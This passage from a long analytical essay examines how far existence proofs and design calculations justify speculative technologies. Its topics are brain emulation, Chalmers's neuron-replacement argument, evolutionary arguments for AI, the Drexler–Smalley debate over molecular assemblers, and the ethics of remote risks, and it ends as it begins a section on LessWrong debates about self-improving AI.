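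To extend the argument from brains to computers, Chalmers needs another premise, that a computer can reproduce, closely enough, everything in the brain that affects behaviour. He bases this on the principle that computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, which some critics reject. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, builders could use the same quantum processes in an artificial device. This would preserve the conclusion that there will be AI, but the AI would no longer be a program running on a computer, so the reply doesn't support the claim that a digital computer can match a person.

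To build an intelligent machine, people also have to discover which features of the brain matter, measure them, and afford to reproduce them in a machine. The existence of brains doesn't guarantee that they can do any of this. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can do so without understanding how the brain works. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case with birds, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, but the existence of birds could not show how long people would take.

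A sceptic who says that no physical device could ever do what people do has to explain what is special about the brain, which is a physical device that does.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues separately that an emulated brain would be conscious. He imagines tiny machines entering a person's head. One attaches to a nerve cell, learns how the cell responds to its inputs, and replaces it. It then moves on to the next cell, until the whole brain is artificial. Each new part behaves exactly like the part it replaces, so the person acts as before throughout and, if asked, says that nothing has changed.

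There are three things that could happen to the person's consciousness:

- It disappears suddenly when one particular part is replaced. The replacement of that part could be divided into ten smaller replacements, and those divided again, until the change that switches off a whole mind is as small as a piece of one cell. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
- It fades gradually. At some stage the person might see in black and white while insisting, sincerely, that the colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone with a working mind could be so wrong about their own experience.
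- It stays. Chalmers concludes that this is by far the most plausible outcome.

The person's own testimony cannot decide between these outcomes, because the set-up guarantees that the person will report no change whether or not consciousness fades. The argument depends instead on how implausible it is to be that badly mistaken about oneself. In a 1992 book, Searle described such a case, in which the patient feels his experience shrinking and hears his own voice, outside his control, say that everything is fine. Some patients blinded by brain damage also insist that they can see. But they have lost abilities as well as experiences, and the mistake is harder to believe in Chalmers's story because the person there has lost no ability. Chalmers later conceded that fading consciousness is strange but not logically impossible.

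Pigliucci returned to the subject in a 2014 chapter, *Mind uploading*. According to a summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he thinks an uploaded brain is unlikely to be conscious, and argues against both the theory that the mind is a computation and the theory that only its causal organisation matters. By making these arguments instead of only asking for reasons, he took on a burden of proof himself. The summary's author finds merit in some of his arguments but thinks others don't address what Chalmers said.

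The replacement story adds very little support for claims about ability. If every part does exactly what the old part did, the whole will obviously do what the old whole did. But the important claim, that someone can make such parts, is a premise of the story. Chalmers says he assumes that an artificial system with the same organisation as the brain is possible, in order to ask whether it would be conscious. He adds that if a nerve cell's behaviour cannot be computed, no program could have that organisation. Awret reports that Greenfield accepted the scenario as logical and plausible in concept but called it meaningless and unhelpful in reality.

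### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does. They divided the task into scanning the brain, turning the scans into a model, and running the model. They thought emulation might be possible within decades, but Chalmers was a little sceptical.

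Computing power is no longer the main difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, take several costs from the roadmap. A very simple model of a nerve cell needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of the cell's life, and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. A human brain has just under 10^11 nerve cells, so the realistic model would need around 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18. (A model that also follows the branches of each cell would cost a thousand to ten thousand times more, and moving data around the machine adds to the difficulty.)

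What researchers lack is knowledge of what to run. A connectome is a map of the nerve cells in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. The best-known ones cover the following animals:

| Animal | Neurons in the animal | Extent of the map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) | Zigzag crawling towards a target |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | Whole brain of an adult female (2024) | Some responses to taste, touch and moving images |
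| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | Responses of recorded cells to new videos |

The worm is the most sobering case, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for about forty years and no model yet reproduces the whole range of its behaviour. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because cells also influence each other by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue. A wiring diagram does not show these chemical signals and gives at best a rough idea of each connection's strength. In 2024 a Chinese group built a model worm with a simulated body. The model included 136 of the nerve cells, and the group had to adjust the strengths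 of their connections until the activity resembled recordings from live worms.

Results from the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024 researchers modelled nearly its entire brain with very simple nerve cells, using a map of the connections and a prediction of which cells excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting cells, it correctly predicted other cells that take part in feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions. This is evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But the model left out the chemicals that change a fly's state, such as those that make it hungry, and it did not learn.

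The mouse project recorded the activity of about 75,000 nerve cells in a piece of tissue about the size of a grain of sand while the mouse watched videos, then mapped more than 500 million connections in the tissue. A separate model predicts how those cells respond to videos the model has not seen. It learned from the recordings, much as a language model learns from text. Because it imitates the tissue without being built up from its parts, its success provides little evidence about whether a map of connections is enough for an emulation.

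Between 1986 and 2024, the largest fully mapped adult brain grew about 460-fold in neuron count. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. If mapping continued to grow at the same rate, it would reach a whole human brain in about 83 years, early in the next century. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, as Pigliucci warned against, and it covers only mapping, which has not been enough to emulate even the worm's brain. Still, it is more consistent with Chalmers's estimate of centuries than with the roadmap's estimate of decades. None of these projects has come close to showing that people can emulate a human brain, though they have not met an obstacle in principle.

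### The cost of rerunning evolution

The evolutionary argument does not require a map of the brain. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of it. According to the argument from problem difficulty, intelligence cannot be terribly hard to design if a blind process produced it, so clever engineers should be able to design it too. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could repeat the process by letting programs vary and compete on a fast enough computer.

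Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument from problem difficulty requires confidence in engineers, which must rest on evidence other than evolution. Someone confident enough that engineers can solve even extremely hard problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms allows a calculation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost of simulating every nervous system that evolution had to work with:

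1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many nerve cells as a fruit fly, taken as 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect nerve cells.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must go a billion times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 nerve cells in real time.
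4. Each simulated cell needs between about one operation a second, for models that lump many cells together, and 10^10, for very detailed ones.

They give the total as 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. Multiplying these figures out gives 10^34 at the low end, so the bottom of their range looks about a thousand times too low. The fastest computer in 2012 performed 10^16. Computers had been improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, and at that rate they would reach about 10^31 after a century. Today's best machines, at around 10^18, are still short by a factor of 10^16 on the most favourable assumptions, which require 10^34.

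Engineers would not have to repeat everything, however. Much of evolution was unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it often selected against larger brains because they use energy and take longer to mature. An engineer could avoid all this and set tests that reward intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". The project might be feasible today if the reduction were 25 orders of magnitude, but would remain infeasible for a very long time if it were only 5. The calculation doesn't refute the argument from evolutionary algorithms, but the argument's supporters still need evidence of how large the reduction would be.

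The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Simple artificial worlds, like those of board games, would add little. Simulating a world down to its atoms would make the total absurdly large, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence requires that much detail.

### Why observers always find that they evolved

Both versions of the argument rely on the premise that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Evolution's success on Earth does not establish this, because of a selection effect. Even if intelligence had evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone asking the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that they had all bought winning tickets, whatever the odds of winning.

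Suppose that life exists on a million planets. On the Easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on half of them, which is 500,000. On the Hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 100,000, which is ten. Someone who gives each hypothesis a probability of 50% then takes into account that intelligence evolved on Earth. The result depends on how they think about being an observer:

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio in favour of Easy | Probability of Easy afterwards |
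|---|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | 50,000 | 99.998% |
| I am a random member of the observers who exist | 1 | 50% |
| As above, and my existence favours hypotheses with more observers | 50,000 | 99.998% |

The first row does not account for the selection effect. It would be right for an astronomer who picked a distant planet at random and found intelligent life there, but Earth was not picked at random.

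The second row uses the Self-Sampling Assumption. If the universe is large enough to contain some observers under either hypothesis, every observer will live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Observing this is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses and doesn't favor either one.

The third row adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats one's own existence as more likely the more observers there are. If Easy is true, there are 50,000 times as many observers, so one's existence is 50,000 times as likely. The selection effect then disappears, and evolution's success on Earth is excellent evidence again.

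Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person who wakes up and has not yet seen their room number should think tails a hundred times likelier than heads because they exist, which seems a lot to infer from waking up. Without the assumption, the person starts at even odds. But if they then find that their number is between 1 and 10, they should think heads a hundred times likelier, since everybody would have such a number after heads and only 1% would after tails. With the assumption, the same discovery brings them back to even odds. Both answers have defenders, and the question remains open.

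Under Shulman and Bostrom's version of the Hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The Self-Indication Assumption then favours easy evolution so heavily that no biological discovery could outweigh it. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there might be an infinite universe full of people like themselves must become certain that there is one. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but those who think fossils and genes should matter more will want evidence that does not depend on it.

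### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Some evidence avoids the selection effect. Observers must find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but not that other animals did. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it evolved on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us. People can exist without bats, so finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the higher figure over the lower one by 100, even under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

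Simpler forms of intelligence have evolved several times. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits, suggests that getting from the worm's nervous system to a crow's does not require extraordinary luck.

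In a set of slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The difficult step may instead lie between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, and every later clever animal inherited that trait.

Traits that evolved separately can still depend on the same lucky inheritance. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. Nerve cells might have a similarly lucky inherited feature. Separate lineages could also have benefited from the same lucky event. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago helped mammals and birds to spread, so the success of crows and elephants may depend partly on the same accident as ours. Octopuses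 are better evidence in this respect, because the sea had a different history.

The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence is harder to assess, since human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Its rarity may not show that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. People have driven many animals extinct and are the only surviving human species.

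The timing of evolution provides another check. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a burglar has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Some locks would take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Most burglars fail. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent long on one ran out of time. The time left at the end is also about as long as each hard lock took.

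Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, each expected to take longer than the whole habitable period, then a planet where intelligence does evolve has a probability of about (4.5/5.6)^*n* of reaching it as early as Earth did. Hanson's calculation gives 21% for seven steps, and the formula gives about 1% for twenty. Earth's timing is therefore evidence against dozens of hard steps in human evolution. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

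A single hard step could still defeat the evolutionary argument, because the model limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was. In the burglar analogy, a successful break-in looks the same whether the hardest lock takes an average of a hundred hours or a million years to open. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives the evolutionary argument at most moderate support without the Self-Indication Assumption, and strong support with it. Chalmers accepted that the doubts about luck and complexity were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role, and he relied mainly on the emulation argument.

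## Molecular nanotechnology and the Drexler–Smalley debate

Chalmers reasoned from an existing machine, the human brain, to one that people could build. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the same kind of argument about chemistry since 1981. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order set by genetic instructions. Drexler concluded that people could build programmable machines on a similar scale, later called assemblers. These would make a far wider range of things by holding reactive molecules in place while they bond. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that people would never build such machines. Their dispute is a useful comparison because nobody's view of the mind depends on who was right.

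### Drexler's argument from cells and known laws

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed to reach this goal in stages:

1. Design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and have bacteria produce them.
2. Combine the proteins into machines that grip and move other molecules. Cells already contain suitable parts, such as collagen fibres that act as cables and the rotary motors that drive swimming bacteria.
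3. Use those machines to build a second generation from stiffer materials, which would not need water or moderate temperatures.

In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to block the plan at the start. Drexler replied that an engineer's task is easier than a scientist's, because the engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids, with twenty kinds to choose from at each position, can have about 10^1300 sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be 10^600 to choose from. (Nobody could find one of those by random search, so the argument also requires designers to know what makes a protein fold predictably. Drexler listed several features they could use.)

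Drexler then argued that anyone who denies that advanced molecular machines are feasible must believe that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. He thought this would require "some general principle precluding success" and could not see what that principle might be. Like Lycan's rule, this is a fair demand of anyone who says that assemblers are impossible, but it does not answer doubts about practical feasibility. If the plan involves twenty independent engineering problems and each has a 90% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is only 12%.

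Drexler later called his method "exploratory engineering". *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his description of it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he uses design calculations to find a lower bound on what future technology could do, and takes rockets as his example. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the key equation in 1903:

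gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass when full / mass when empty)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. By the rocket equation, a single-stage rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. Anyone could work this out before a suitable rocket existed, and a cleverer design could only improve on the result. But no one could learn from the equation how to make a tank that light, and the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

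Drexler left wide margins in his estimates. He allowed a block of about 100 million atoms for each bit or logic operation in a molecular computer, and still calculated that a cubic centimetre could hold 10^15 such blocks. Margins like these guard against overestimating what a finished device could do, but they guard much less against the possibility that nobody finds a way to build one.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

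Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He set out his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001. He began by calculating that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything, so it would have to copy itself to make useful amounts of material. If it consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After a minute of doubling there would be about 10^18 assemblers, which could together make 50 kilograms a second. If such machines escaped control, they might consume everything on Earth.

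He gave two reasons why nobody needed to worry:

- **Fat fingers.** In an ordinary reaction, between five and fifteen atoms move together in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each of them. Since the manipulators also consist of atoms, they would not all fit.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms at the tip of a manipulator would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it often could not let go in the right place.

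Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". This claim of impossibility needs more support than he gave. He said that releasing an atom would *often* be impossible, so it might sometimes work, and an engineer could then choose those cases.

In a 2003 open letter, Drexler replied that no one had proposed an assembler with such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, added that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to bond carbon monoxide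 to an iron atom. In 2003 a group in Japan used a similar tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface by mechanical force and put an atom in the gap.

These experiments and the ribosome show that neither problem is fundamental, but not that the method works for enough different reactions to build a computer or a second assembler. Smalley himself had once accepted part of the plan. Bishop (1997) quotes him in a mailing-list post as saying that Drexler's robot "almost certainly will work" at lengths above one nanometre. Freitas and Merkle suggested making small parts by ordinary chemistry and having the machine assemble them. The parts would still have to bond correctly where they met, so some of Smalley's worry about control remains.

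### The exchange of 2003

Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. In the first, an open letter, Drexler compared his assemblers with enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water and that living things cannot make steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He argued that assemblers using enzymes therefore could not make most of what modern technology needs. If assemblers used something like enzymes that worked without water, he wrote, Drexler should describe this new chemistry.

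Drexler answered that his proposed factories contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, and keeping them apart until then prevents most unwanted reactions. He expected a device to carry out millions of steps a second as reliably as a computer switches. He cited his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but not usually the desired one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Controlling the others, he argued, would take something like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid for it to work in.

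Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had reported an enzyme that worked at 100°C in a solvent containing almost no water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler says he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

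Smalley's question about the list of reactions was much better. A general-purpose assembler must be able to perform many different reactions, so a proposal for one needs evidence that many are possible. Drexler had made the proposal and knew its details, so it was reasonable to expect him to produce that evidence. He offered theory and computer models, which gave the proposal some support, but very few experiments.

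Smalley then overreached by claiming that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea could not work. Lacking a plan is a good reason to doubt that success is near, but people lack plans for many things that turn out to be possible. Tsiolkovsky, for example, had no working strategy for building a rocket in 1903.

Freitas and Merkle argued that a single feasible design is enough to prove feasibility. They were right, but a design on paper is proof only if people can make the parts, which was the point in dispute. The New Atlantis (2004) defended Drexler by arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the twelve years since he set out his ideas in detail. Even if that was true, Drexler was in much the same position as Turing in 1950, who had answers to his critics but had no machine to demonstrate his claim.

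Both men also appealed to consequences. Smalley had read thirty school essays on the subject. Nearly half the students assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. He accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler warned that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. The danger could justify studying assemblers or reassuring people about them, but it is not evidence of whether they would work.

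### The 2006 review and the state of the field

In December 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid arrange themselves through random motion and mutual attraction. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that it was already used to make materials and simple devices. The committee then chose to consider the harder question of whether people could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

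Errors were one of its main concerns. Simple self-assembly cannot correct them, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts. If a machine building Smalley's imaginary billion-atom nanobot misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would contain about 1,000 errors. Drexler had pointed out in 1981 that some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10^11 units. At that rate, about one nanobot in a hundred would contain an error. Checking the work makes such rates possible. If the first attempt goes wrong once in 10,000 times and a check misses one error in 1,000, the final rate is one in ten million. Cells do this for DNA, but nobody had done it for the materials in Drexler's designs.

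The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. Calculating that a structure would be stable, it noted, "does not tell one how to build it". It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding research that could produce demonstrations. This was a sensible division of the burden of proof, because Drexler had justified doing experiments but not confidence in the result, and Smalley had not shown that experiments would be a waste of money.

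Since then, the first stage of Drexler's plan has gone well. Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues reported in 2003 that a protein they had designed, with a fold unknown in nature, folded as intended. DeepMind's AlphaFold program could not accurately predict the shapes of most natural proteins until 2020, so Drexler was right that design could succeed before general prediction did. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.

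Progress on machines that build other molecules has been slower. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in the order it meets them. It works on the same general principle as a ribosome but takes hours per step, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten amino acids a second. What the ring-shaped molecule makes also depends on how the chemists build the track, so it is far from a general-purpose machine.

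No one has built the assembler that Drexler described. Contrary Research reports that making nanoscale objects remains piecemeal work, and quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that researchers were still building tools to build the tools needed to make further tools. Freitas and Merkle had suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that the first automatic replicating machine, a Lego robot, came 45 years after the first hand-operated one, a set of wooden blocks. They then added 45 years to the dates of experiments in 1970 and 1974 in which biologists assembled a living amoeba from the parts of several others. The forecast failed, having been based on their assumption that two very different technologies would develop at the same pace.

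### Flight and the chain reaction

People who defend a speculative technology often cite earlier technologies that experts dismissed. Freitas and Merkle cite aircraft, the flight to the moon and the atomic bomb. They compare chemists who reject assemblers with Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off.

Birds provided an existence proof for aircraft. The astronomer Simon Newcomb accepted this but argued, shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, that size was the obstacle. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. The geometry is right, but engineers can deal with the extra load in two ways. They can make the machine fly faster, since lift increases with the square of speed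 and the same wings can carry twice the load at a speed 41% higher. They can also change the machine's shape. The Wrights' machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had 47 square metres of thin cloth wing, so each square metre carried about seven kilograms, less than half the load on a swan's wing. Newcomb had shown that an enlarged bird would struggle to fly, but he applied that result to all practical flying machines.

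No existence proof was known for the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time fired charged particles at nuclei, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After about 81 doublings there would be one neutron for every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

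Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. He patented the idea in 1934 and spent years looking, without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, to say that it could be withdrawn. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and experiments in 1939 showed that each split released more than one neutron on average. A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in 1942. If uranium and every other available element had released too few neutrons, Szilard's reasoning would have been just as good and there would have been no reactor. (In 1972 French scientists found that a natural chain reaction had run in a uranium deposit in Gabon about two billion years ago. An existence proof had been in the ground all along.)

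Drexler's case falls between the case for flight and Szilard's. Like the advocates of flight, he could point to working examples in nature. But his later machines differ from a ribosome much more than an aeroplane differs from a bird, and his case for them depended, like Szilard's, on finding reactions with the right properties.

### The visionaries nobody remembers

In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, but "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong". The second half sounds true because people mostly hear about experts who turned out to be wrong. The physicists who called John Keely's engine impossible were right, because it would have produced energy from nothing. From the 1870s, Keely took investors' money in Philadelphia for the engine, which he said drew enormous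 power from a little water, and he complained that scientists were closed-minded. After his death in 1898, investigators found a heavy steel sphere under his laboratory that could have stored compressed air to drive his demonstrations.

The atomic aeroplane is a closer comparison for a proposal based on accepted physics than Keely's engine, which broke a known law. Between 1946 and 1961 the US government spent about $1 billion on developing a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, so the physics was sound. But shielding the crew made the aircraft very heavy, a crash would have spread radioactive material, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

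The cases people remember can greatly overstate how often dismissed proposals succeed. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 bold proposals and 20 eventually worked. If popular histories include 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures, a reader who counts the cases will conclude that 60% of dismissed proposals succeed, when the true figure is 2%.

Visionaries who were proved right are still good evidence against the rule that whatever eminent experts dismiss must fail. To estimate how often such proposals succeed, somebody would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out, for example by listing every machine that engineers proposed in 1900 with published calculations but no working model. The National Research Council's comparison was fairer than most. It placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's rockets, which people have since built, and studies of space elevators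 (cables that would carry loads from the ground into orbit), which nobody has built.

### "If and then"

While engineers argued over whether assemblers would work, ethicists were already discussing what to do about them. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this in a 2007 article, *If and Then*. He said writers often open with a possible technology ("if people could do this") and continue with a consequence that seems to need attention now ("then we would face that problem"). Readers then expect the technology to arrive, although nobody has given them a reason to. He also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote possibilities neglect the technology that already exists. In 2007, for instance, sunscreens already contained nanoparticles whose effects on health were still under study.

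The chance of a disaster from assemblers is the chance that people build them multiplied by the chance of a disaster if they do. If those chances were 2% and 30%, the overall chance would be 0.6%. Someone who ignores the "if" would worry about a 30% risk, which is fifty times too high. Nordmann is right that this is a mistake, and the remedy is to include the chance that people build assemblers in the calculation.

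In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to critics of speculative ethics. She argued that a rule against discussing speculative scenarios would leave society unprepared for some important ethical challenges. She also argued that likelihood alone cannot determine how much attention a scenario deserves, because the stakes also matter, just as homeowners insure against fire rather than against losing umbrellas, although losing an umbrella is much more likely.

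Her reply answers the proposal to ignore unlikely technologies, but only partly answers Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention. Time spent on assemblers is still time not spent on the nanoparticles in sunscreen. Choosing between the two requires rough estimates for both, and a claim about what would follow if assemblers were built doesn't provide them.

### When a chance of one in a thousand is enough

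The prudential burden, the standard of proof set by the consequences of a mistake, applies here. If a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of the danger exceeds 0.1%. At a probability of 0.5%, spending 1 averts an expected loss of 5. Someone who buys the precaution at that probability should still be 99.5% sure that the danger will not arise, so disbelief in assemblers is not by itself a reason to oppose it.

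The threshold rises if the precaution may not work or if the money could do more good elsewhere:

| Chance that the precaution works | Expected loss the same money could avert elsewhere | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 or less | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 or less | 1% |
| 100% | 20 | 2% |
| 10% | 20 | 20% |

Speculative technologies often belong in the bottom row. Nobody knows what the machines would look like, so early precautions may well be useless. Nordmann's point about neglected problems appears in the second column.

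The obvious objection is that this kind of reasoning could justify precautions against any remote danger, since anyone who wants a precaution can describe a larger loss until the threshold is low enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Whenever Pascal says the promise is improbable, the mugger offers a greater reward, until Pascal calculates that he should hand over the wallet.

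One answer is that describing a larger loss provides no evidence that it will happen. Nor can anyone estimate risks precisely enough to apply a threshold of one in a trillion, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that. Anyone who claims a danger should therefore describe a mechanism that accepted science allows and give some reason to think people could bring it about. Unlike Bostrom's mugger, Drexler met that standard, at least well enough to justify further study.

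Fears of unlikely catastrophes can also support opposite precautions. In a 2000 *Wired* essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people should give up research into dangerous technologies such as self-replicating nanobots. Drexler thought that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. If each policy is justified only by a tiny probability of catastrophe, the two arguments cancel out unless there is evidence that one catastrophe is more likely or worse than the other.

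Neither answer is a reason to dismiss a danger with a known mechanism and a probability of, say, 1%, since people insure against such dangers all the time. If an experiment would show whether the danger is real and costs much less than the precaution, say a tenth as much, it is usually better to run the experiment before deciding, provided that the danger will not arrive in the meantime.

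## Evidence and thought experiments on LessWrong, 2010–2015

Members of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, also constantly discussed whether a speculative danger deserves money now. Many expected a machine with human-level intelligence to improve its own design, use the better design to improve itself again, and perhaps become far more capable than people within days. They called this going "foom". Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a charity that aimed to make such machines safe, and had explained his reasoning in hundreds of essays known as the Sequences. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum as XiXiDu, repeatedly asked other members for their evidence.

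### The brain as a proof of concept

In the winter of 2010–11, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the technology executive Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in donations to the institute. In the forum's thread about the offer, one member claimed that there was enough evidence to convince even a sceptic. When others asked for the evidence, the member cited human brains as a proof of concept, arguing that if a lump of flesh can be intelligent, AI must be possible, even if engineers have to simulate a brain atom by atom.

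Brains prove that matter can be intelligent, though Chalmers's critics showed that they do not prove people can copy them. But most of Kruel's doubts were about what would happen after somebody built a human-level machine. He doubted that it would improve itself quickly, that the result would be dangerous by default, and that the institute could do anything about it. No brain has ever redesigned itself, so brains do not prove that any of these things is possible.

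The member also tried to extend the proof to foom, arguing that because people have used their intelligence to build faster computers, a mind running on a fast computer would build even faster ones, and so on. Another member objected that Robin Hanson had debated foom with Yudkowsky at length without being convinced. Hanson's disagreement counts against the claim that the evidence would convince any sceptic, though it does not show that foom is unlikely.

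Two participants in the thread who both thought human-level AI possible made very different guesses about self-improvement. One expected more than 99% of human-level machines to be unable to improve themselves much. The other guessed that 75% would try, that 95% of those would keep a backup, and that half of those would correctly tell good changes from bad ones, for a combined figure of about 35%.

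### Kruel's premises

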